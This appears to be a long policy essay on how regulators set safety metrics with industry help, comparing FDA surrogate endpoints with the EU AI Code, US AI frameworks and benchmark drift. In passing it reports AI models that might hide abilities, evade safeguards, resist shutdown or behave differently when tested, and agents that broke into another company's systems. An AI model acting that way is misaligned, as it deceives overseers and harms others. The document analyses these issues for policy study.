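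AI developers have a similar advantage. To check a chatbot's refusal rate for trial-level surrogacy, a regulator would need the developer's old versions and its records of what users asked them. The developer's engineers may also know about failures that outsiders haven't seen. Suppose they have noticed that most dangerous advice comes late in long conversations. A regulator that didn't talk to them could spend a year writing its 500 prompts as single messages, and the chatbot would pass the test easily.

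But those engineers also know which test their chatbot would pass. A regulator can't get their knowledge without their conflict of interest, so it needs a way to check what the company tells it. People in medicine have done this at least once, and may be doing it again.

The first case is HIV. CD4 counts had proved a poor guide to whether a drug helped, but by the mid-1990s laboratories could measure viral load, the amount of virus in a patient's blood. Scientists from drug companies, universities and government pooled data from many trials to see whether treatments that lowered viral load also delayed AIDS and death. The FDA's advisers discussed the analyses in 1997, and the agency later accepted viral load for ordinary approvals as well as accelerated ones. The biology made viral load a more promising measure, because the virus causes the disease, whereas extra heartbeats may only have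 been a sign of a damaged heart.

The second case is the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Newly diagnosed patients now typically live for seven to ten years, so a trial that measures survival takes a very long time. Older drugs could win accelerated approval by shrinking the cancer in enough patients, but new treatments do that in more than 90% of newly diagnosed patients, which leaves little room to show an improvement. The alternative is to measure minimal residual disease, the few cancer cells that may remain after treatment, using a test that can find one among 100,000 normal cells.

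Two research groups, one at the University of Miami and one international, pooled past trials and asked the FDA to accept the measure. The Miami group analyzed eight datasets covering 4,907 patients, according to MSK's *A New Endpoint for Accelerated Approvals in Multiple Myeloma*, an interview with doctors at the New York cancer hospital. The FDA also ran its own analysis of data from earlier applications. On 12 April 2024, its cancer advisers voted 12–0 that the evidence supported using residual disease for accelerated approval.

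The vote was a qualified endorsement. The FDA had found a strong link between residual disease and later outcomes in individual patients. Across trials, however, it found only a "weak-to-moderate" link with the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, and no link with overall survival, Fierce Pharma reported. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) record that some members worried that trials using the measure might miss side effects. One member said the measure fell short of true surrogacy but met the lower standard for accelerated approval, according to Oncology Nursing News.

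The advisers were willing to accept a weaker surrogate partly because the FDA could correct a mistake. Citeline's *Minimal Residual Disease Gains Max US FDA AdComm Support For Myeloma Trials* reports that speakers repeatedly cited the agency's new powers to withdraw accelerated approvals. In the draft guidance that followed, *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), the FDA prefers randomised trials that go on to measure cancer growth and survival. It advises companies to enrol every patient before analysing residual disease, so that promising early results don't lead patients in the comparison group to drop out. The guidance also notes that the pooled trials did not include CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's own modified immune cells, and that the FDA does not yet accept the measure for long-term maintenance treatment.

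The FDA collaborated closely with outside parties in these cases as well as in the failures. It wrote a combined briefing document for the advisers with the two myeloma groups, as it had with Biogen for aducanumab. But the myeloma document included the agency's own, less favorable analysis, and no drug's approval depended on the advisers' vote. With aducanumab, the FDA turned to amyloid after it knew the drug's results. For ANCHOR, it privately agreed with one company to use triglycerides, based on an analogy with statins. In HIV and myeloma, researchers compared the surrogate with later outcomes across many trials before the FDA accepted it, and no single company controlled the analysis.

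Two examples chosen because they went well can't prove that this way of working prevents failures. The myeloma measure hasn't yet had time to fail. The adviser who said it fell short of true surrogacy also warned that accepting it would "change the incentive structure" for drug development. Companies may now favour drugs that clear the last detectable cells over drugs that help patients live longer, which could weaken whatever link the old trials showed. RAPS also reported that some commenters on the 2026 guidance asked the FDA to consider extending the measure to other blood cancers. The analyses behind the vote, however, were of myeloma.

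## Where do AI developers already help set the criteria?

Makers of AI medical devices can already make an agreement with the FDA, similar to Amarin's, that settles in advance how the agency will judge later versions of their software. The arrangements for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, are looser and mostly newer. The European Union invited developers to comment on successive drafts of a code for their most capable models. The US government consulted three developers about a framework that it has kept secret. California and New York require developers to write their own safety rules and can fine developers that break them.

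### Medical devices that change after approval

Software that reads medical scans often improves when its maker retrains it on new images, but a significant change normally requires a new application to the FDA. Under a law passed in December 2022, a company can instead include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application. According to FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should list the planned changes, set out a protocol for making and testing each one, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release any listed update without applying again, as long as the update passes the agreed tests.

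Suppose a program looks for bleeding on brain scans, and its plan requires every new version to find at least 90% of the bleeds in a set of test scans. The company proposed the measure and the pass mark, and the FDA accepted them. The company then tests each update and decides whether it passes. In its guidance, the FDA tells companies to keep the test scans separate from the training scans and asks them to mention the plan in the product's labelling and public summary. Outsiders can therefore learn that a plan exists, but they usually can't see the whole protocol.

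These plans have more legal force than most arrangements for general-purpose models. If an update fails the tests or falls outside the plan, the company can't use the plan to release it. But the detection rate is a surrogate for timely treatment, which is what patients need. The FDA may not review that surrogate again before the tenth update reaches hospitals.

### How Europe drafted its code

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, meaning harms that could spread widely across the EU. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, including which tests to run and what counts as an acceptable result. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code or in some other way.

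The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code, starting in September 2024. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, say the Commission's AI Office chose them partly because they had no financial interests in the industry. About 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. The experts received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. They also held separate workshops for model developers.

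The Commission was open about the companies' role. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that when the final text was published in July 2025, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, and Meta refused.

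### Which harms the Code covers

The list of risks shrank during drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, named six, according to the law firm DLA Piper: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The third draft, from March 2025, named four. It merged automated AI research into loss of control and moved discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration", along with privacy, threats to democracy and harm to the environment.

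The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), keeps the same four risks, which every signatory must assess. It also requires developers to search systematically for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and to explain the search to the AI Office. This is stricter than the third draft's "potential consideration". But the developer still decides which of the risks it finds are systemic, so a company unwilling to test for discrimination can argue that it doesn't have to.

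### Who chooses the tests and the pass marks

Developers choose their own tests under the Code, but the tests must be at least "state of the art". Oliver and colleagues had defined that as whatever is up to date according to "relevant industry consensus", or whatever the AI Office confirms in guidance. The office could also list methods as insufficient. Until it issued such guidance, industry opinion would have set the minimum standard.

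Developers also help set the thresholds for acceptable risk. For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable levels of capability, called tiers, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. At least one tier must be beyond what the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors such as a test that underestimates what the model can do.

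Suppose two companies test whether a model can break into a simulated office network. One requires extra safeguards if the model succeeds in at least three attempts out of ten, and the other sets the threshold at eight. A model that succeeds five times would need extra safeguards at the first company but not at the second. Both companies could comply with the Code if they justified their choices, because it specifies what a threshold should look like but not how high it should be.

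The third draft also had developers judge their models against criteria they had set themselves, so this was not a last-minute concession. The second draft had included more specific measures, key performance indicators for checking whether companies were keeping their commitments. The drafters removed these from the third draft and told participants not to expect them back.

At least one lobbyist had asked for a change here. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, said the indicators "set perverse incentives and would distract from real model safety". But the experts also had their own reason, since one of their drafting principles was to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics so that companies would find the rules harder to circumvent. The German banks show why circumvention is a reasonable worry. However, officials are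 left with fewer common figures for comparing developers.

### Who runs the tests and reads the results

The third draft said developers should get an independent assessment before releasing a model, unless they could show that the model was safe enough not to need one. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, objected that a company could avoid outside scrutiny by citing its own expertise or by comparing the model with a "similarly safe" one.

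Companies, by contrast, opposed making outside assessment mandatory. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another unsigned paper in the German register, recommended that the Code only encourage it. The paper argued that the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, that few people are qualified to do the work, and that nobody has established how to tell whether an outside test is valid. The last two points are fair, but they also apply to internal tests.

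The final Code removed the exemption for companies with enough in-house expertise. Independent evaluators must test the model unless the developer searches for qualified ones and finds none, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one. A think tank called interface had proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search failed. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 working days, also four weeks.

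To qualify for the exemption for similar models, a new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick capability tests, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must have no other reason to think it is riskier. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The developer's choice of quick tests can therefore help determine whether outsiders examine the new model. This probably matters more for small, cheap models than for a company's best one, which will usually score higher than its predecessors.

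When outside evaluators take part, the Code requires developers to give them enough access, computing power and time, and suggests at least 20 working days for most tests. It also says evaluators should be able to test a version of the model with few or no safeguards where appropriate. But the developer appoints the evaluators and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so it also interprets their results.

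The AI Office can check that decision. Before releasing a model, the developer must send the office a report with the results of every relevant test and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each. The office can ask for more examples. An official could then see, for instance, whether the developer had counted a page of warnings followed by the dangerous instructions as a refusal.

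The public sees much less. The second draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports with sensitive passages removed. The third draft required publication only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The final text keeps that condition and requires only summaries.

### Did the companies get privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting before it finished. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, relies on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. They found that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops for model developers.

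The roughly 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to the report's sources, did not receive the minutes. In their own meetings they submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own after the third draft, but one participant said organisers told them that only minor changes were possible by then.

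The Commission rejected the charge. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, its spokesman said nobody had received "structural favouring" and everyone had the same opportunities through the same channels. The separate workshops make the claim of equal opportunity hard to accept. Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true, but access to the drafters matters more than numbers in a meeting where most people can't speak.

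The report's best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional list, and the drafters did so in the third draft. The drafters said they wanted the main list to cover only risks specific to the most capable models, which is how the AI Act defines systemic risk, and thought other laws dealt better with the rest. This explanation is plausible, because weaker AI systems can discriminate too. But the companies also had reason to make this argument, so it is unclear whether they changed the drafters' minds.

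The result alarmed seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act. They wrote that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The wider search for risks in the final text partly addresses their concern.

The campaign groups also criticised three consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, won an award as a Microsoft partner while working on the Code. The paying corporate members of another, CEPS, included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that in June 2025 the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. The consultants organised meetings and, according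 to the groups' sources, reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A slanted summary could have affected the text, but the groups did not present an example of one.

Industry groups thought the drafters had conceded too little. *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, from a technology trade association's Disruptive Competition Project, argued that the third draft went beyond the AI Act, partly because it brought back compulsory outside assessment, which legislators had rejected. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve digital trade associations called the same draft an insufficient step in the right direction. The associations had a legitimate point about process, because a voluntary code should not reverse a decision made by elected legislators. However, a company could decline to sign the code and comply with the Act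 in another way.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some EU politicians had come to measure the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, which let developers press for changes by threatening not to sign. They also write that leading US firms had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the Code. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025.

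Members of the Parliament similarly complained that most developers had reportedly seen the entire final text before publication, while the Parliament had no say in significant late changes. If so, this probably gave companies a more serious advantage than the workshops did, because they could object to particular sentences and nobody else could reply. However, the members were relying on what they had heard and did not identify which changes the companies asked for.

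A comparison of the texts suggests that the companies got only some of what they wanted. They won on discrimination, the performance indicators and publication, and kept control of the pass marks. They lost on outside assessment, and the unsigned paper's request to make manipulation optional also failed. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought during the drafting that successive versions were reducing "both overreach and under-reach" (Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). But for a metric, the pass mark matters more than most of what the companies lost, because an outside evaluator who accurately measures how often a model breaks into a network may have no say in what rate is acceptable.

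### Europe starts to enforce the rules

Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It therefore has the legal power to reject a developer's threshold, though it would need the expertise to explain why the threshold was wrong.

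The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Questions about incidents are useful because, unlike questions about test scores, they start from something that went wrong outside the test.

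### America's secret benchmark and secret framework

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements with developers. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies also planned to work together on how to evaluate the models. The government made further testing agreements in May 2026. Such agreements let officials run tests themselves but do not give the government power to block a release.

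On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that went further on cyberattacks. It told agencies to develop a benchmark, a standard test of how well a model can carry out or assist such attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other security officials. The benchmarking process and the threshold are classified.

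The order also called for a framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or approval. The framework addresses issues such as confidentiality, intellectual property and which partners get early access.

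Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. This is evidence that they helped shape the terms on which the government sees their models, but not that they influenced the benchmark or the threshold, which the order assigns to the NSA director. They may have done so, since the order lets officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", but outsiders have no way to find out.

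Keeping the benchmark secret lets it serve as a held-out test, and publishing a detailed test of hacking ability might help hackers. But secrecy prevents independent researchers from checking whether models with higher scores do more damage. If officials tell developers the threshold, developers may know how close a model is to it, while independent researchers know neither the model's score nor the threshold.

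Secrecy is harder to justify for the framework, because the order did not classify it. The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August, but declined to publish it. Officials reviewed it on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast material just because it was unclassified.

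Taking part may be less voluntary than the order suggests. Forlini reports that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls. It then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available again. This gives developers a good reason to cooperate, whether or not a framework requires it.

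### An accord without a common standard

After the summer's security incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, the White House obtained broader promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a four-point safety accord. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), give the responsible staff enough power to stop models from hacking, undergo independent audits, and have a board committee review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

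On 3 December the White House published target dates for the companies' commitments. By the end of the month, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitments remain voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

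The companies therefore keep almost every decision. The accord names the general subject, but each company writes its own standards, chooses its own auditor and decides what to do about a bad result. Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards, which might allow them to help write better ones. But if auditors can only check whether a company follows its own standards, they would have to pass a company that set itself easy standards and met them.

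Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". It has some value as a start because a company that has hired an auditor and written down its standards gives future regulators something to build on. The accord may also make those standards the obvious starting point for a law.

### State laws that enforce a company's own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a similar approach some legal force. A large developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In it, the company must explain which thresholds it uses to decide whether a model is dangerous, how it reduces the danger, and how it uses outside assessors. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if the company doesn't follow its framework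 or makes false statements about it. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

California's law does define the harm. A catastrophic risk means that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly wrong drug doses in separate conversations would fall outside the definition.

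The developer largely decides everything else. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that solves 60% of a set of biology problems, and its next model scores 65%. Releasing the model without the safeguards while the promise stood would break the law. But the company could first raise the threshold to 70%, provided it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

Publication makes this riskier for the company than it sounds, because journalists, competitors and legislators could all see that it had raised its own threshold just before reaching it. In the EU, the company would have to explain such a change to the AI Office, but perhaps not to the public. California officials, by contrast, can enforce the company's commitment but have little power to object that the original threshold was too high. A company that promises more also takes on more legal risk, so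 the law gives developers a reason to write cautious commitments in vague language.

### Private verifiers in Connecticut and Congress

Another approach is to have private organisations decide whether a developer is safe enough. The government states the outcomes it wants and licenses "independent verification organisations" to work out the technical standards and certify companies against them. Supporters argue that these organisations would know the technology better than a government agency and could update their tests faster than legislators amend a law.

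Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not completely shield it from liability, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from such lawsuits, but it failed.

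The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. The bill had not become law by early December, and its prospects may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

Under these schemes, developers formally do not choose the measure, set the pass mark or run the test. But AI Frontiers points out that they would typically choose and pay their verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. Choosing the verifier also gives them some control over the metric. If one of Connecticut's five verifiers required a chatbot to refuse 99% of dangerous prompts and another required 95%, a developer whose chatbot refused 97% could pass by hiring the second. The state could limit this by setting a minimum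 standard for all five, but it would then need the technical knowledge that the verifiers were supposed to supply.

### A proposal to phase the companies out

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that would use companies' expertise at first and rely on it less later. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded organisation that supervises stockbrokers under federal oversight. The new body's board would include independent technical experts, and most of its money would probably come from AI companies.

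The body would set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, and test those models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception. It would update its tests perhaps every three months. It would develop the tests "in consultation with" the companies at first, and later build up enough expertise to write held-out tests on its own.

Hassabis sees a need to exclude companies from writing the tests, even though he runs a company that the body would test. He also recognises that a regulator need not depend on companies permanently. The weak point of his proposal is the transition, because he gives no date for the independent tests and no way to decide when the body is ready to write them.

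He suggests that companies share their models voluntarily until the assessment has proved "effective and robust", after which the law could quickly require a pass before release. The plan does not require the independent tests to come first. The US could therefore end up legally requiring companies to pass tests they had helped to write, and by then they would have built their products and release schedules around those tests. Congress could avoid this by making a pass compulsory only once the standards body had written its own tests.

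## How could an agreed AI metric drift away from harm?

A test that a developer helped write may be good when the regulator adopts it but misleading two years later. Metric drift is a growing gap between what an agreed metric measures and the harm the regulator wanted it to track. A developer can contribute to drift by choosing a metric that makes its model look better than it is, keeping harms off the agreed list, training the model towards the test, or moving the threshold when a model gets close to it. A regulator can also contribute by keeping a test for too long.

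### Choosing the flattering metric

Suppose several reasonable metrics measure a chatbot's safety. Each gives the true value plus an independent error, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. A regulator that picked a metric without seeing any results would be right on average. But the developer has already scored its chatbot on all of them, and it proposes the one with the highest score, which probably has an error in the chatbot's favour. On average, the highest of two scores overstates safety by about 0.56 units, the highest of five by 1.16 and the highest of ten by 1.54.

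If metrics score safety on a 100-point scale with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 4 points, a chatbot with a true safety of 90 has an 11% chance of reaching a pass mark of 95 on any one metric. If the developer can choose the metric with the highest score from ten, the chance rises to 67%, even though every metric is unbiased.

A developer gains less by choosing among similar metrics. If the metrics' errors have correlation r with one another, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r), because the shared part of the error raises or lowers every score equally. With r = 0.75, the best of ten metrics overstates safety by 0.77 units, compared with 1.54 if the errors were uncorrelated. Choosing among ten refusal tests with similar prompts would therefore help the developer less than choosing among a refusal test, an expert rating and a count of complaints.

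Retesting with new questions would expose a developer that had privately repeated one test until it scored well by chance. It wouldn't fix a metric that makes developers look better than they are because it measures the wrong thing, since the new questions would measure the same thing.

The closest evidence from AI comes from developers choosing among models while the metric stayed fixed. Chatbot Arena is a website where users ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the score of the version they released. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Some of the gain from choosing the best version comes from real differences in quality, but some is luck.

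Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to isolate the effect of chance on scores. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores were within the margin of error. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from this random variation.

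The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues report two simulated gains, about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing twenty, which are inconsistent because more versions should bring a larger gain. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two identical copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points. If those are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 equally good versions would look about 20 points better than it was, enough to gain several places. Neither side is neutral, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on it.

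LMArena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived, if more than ten versions had been in testing at once. New votes remove the effect of luck on the scores, but a version that pleases voters without being better at anything else keeps its advantage.

### Leaving harms off the list

Suppose a chatbot causes 100 injuries a year, 40 of them from wrong drug doses, and the agreed metric counts only the dose injuries. The developer trains the chatbot to give more detailed and confident instructions. Dose injuries fall to 20, but more people follow its advice on electrical repairs, and other injuries rise from 60 to 90. By the agreed metric, harm has halved, but total injuries have risen to 110.

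OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and how it responds. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, the risk that a model could be used to manipulate people, from the framework. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures might well reduce harm, but they don't require the company to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

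The same revision also added research topics, including whether a model can hide its abilities, evade safeguards or prevent its own shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company was therefore not only trying to test less.

The criteria for listing a risk may matter more than any one risk on the list. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects to OpenAI's requirement that a risk be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Thousands of slightly wrong drug doses would probably not meet the last condition. The measurability requirement also keeps a harm off the list if there is no good test for it, which gives the company less reason to develop one.

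Other developers have chosen similar subjects for their tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes tests that mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. One good reason to focus on a few extreme dangers is that a company can study each one properly. But a short list also suits companies that would rather not measure more ordinary harms, and no one can tell from the list alone which reason prevailed.

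### Training towards the test

A developer can raise a score by training its model on the test questions or on similar ones. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model, varying only the share of training data that came from Chatbot Arena (0%, 30% or 70%). Another AI model then compared each copy's answers to 500 Arena questions with a Meta model's answers. The three copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra wins did not reflect broader knowledge.

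LMArena objected that a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge differs from the live website. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between results on the two, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. MMLU could also miss a real improvement in conversation. The experiment is still good evidence that training on similar questions can double a model's score on one test without improving its score on another.

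Developers did not have equal access to those questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data. The data would have helped a developer prepare, partly because users repeat questions. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word.

A developer can also get access to a test by paying for it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and has access to all but 50 of the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know about the arrangement. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and did not get it until the run-up to the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model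 in December 2024. OpenAI said that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rival models managed about 2%.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, and without OpenAI's money the test might not exist. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes a statement from Epoch that the two organisations had a verbal agreement against such training, but outsiders had to rely on that promise. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch's own test in April 2025 gave o3 a lower score than OpenAI had announced. The two tests may have used different versions of the model or different amounts of computing power, so the gap isn't evidence of memorisation.

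The 50 withheld solutions are a partial remedy, since a model that had memorised answers should do worse on those problems. But 50 problems are so few that, if a model solves about 30% overall, the gap between the 50 and the other 250 would have to exceed roughly 14 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The 50 are also not a true held-out test, because OpenAI receives the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

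A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whether or not it has seen the questions.

### Keeping a test after it has aged

SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of programming ability for 18 months before OpenAI, which created it in August 2024, gave it up. It contains 500 faults from 12 public software projects. A model has to repair each fault, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI drew the faults from an older set after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems to remove the bad ones.

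By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not reliably solved. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some hidden tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description had left out.

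That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%.

But the models had been trained on some of the answers. The problems and the human repairs were public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and each reproduced details of some problems or their repairs. Google's model reproduced parts of a repair word for word when given only the problem's identifying code. Another OpenAI model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

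Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, while flawed questions make it look less capable. An underestimate is dangerous if the regulator uses the score to decide which models need safeguards. Nobody can correct the score by subtracting these effects, because their sizes are unknown.

OpenAI published this evidence against its own test, recommended a replacement and stopped reporting scores. If a law had set a threshold on SWE-bench Verified, the regulator would have had to notice the flaws or hear about them from a developer, and then change the rule.

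Regular reviews would help, but age is a poor guide to when a test needs replacing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes a study of 60 widely used AI tests, 29 of which had largely stopped separating the best models. These included 54.5% of the tests more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old. Developers typically respond by writing a harder version, according to the Frontier Model Forum. That separates the models again, but the new version needs its own evidence that the scores predict harm, and a regulator can't get that evidence if it has stopped collecting data on injuries after release.

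### Moving the threshold when a model nears it

AI developers publish dated versions of their safety frameworks, so readers can see how the thresholds have changed. Some of these frameworks now have legal force, but the companies still write them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of changes since 2023, and Anthropic (2026) explained the largest revision in a separate post. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Google DeepMind (2025) revised its own that September. The table lists some of the main changes and the reasons the companies gave.

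| Date | Company | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A model's ability to copy itself and operate independently leads to more tests, and no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | At the level first chosen, the ability did not justify those safeguards |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | The maximum interval between full assessments rises from three months to six | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing |
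| April 2025 | OpenAI | The company may release "high risk" models with safeguards; the limit had been "medium" | Two clear levels, each tied to specific commitments |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | A security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse was likelier to come from users who got round its safeguards |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | "Sharpened" definitions of critical capability levels | To identify the threats that need the strictest controls |
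| February 2026 | Anthropic | The company no longer promises to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its rivals do | If careful companies paused alone, careless ones would set the pace; one company could not provide some safeguards alone |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | The threshold for automated AI research requires overall progress to speed up | Steady progress might simply continue, and the threshold concerns runaway acceleration |

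Not every change loosened the rules. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and one for help with state weapons programmes in March 2025. OpenAI's move from "medium" to "high" was smaller than it looks because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied.

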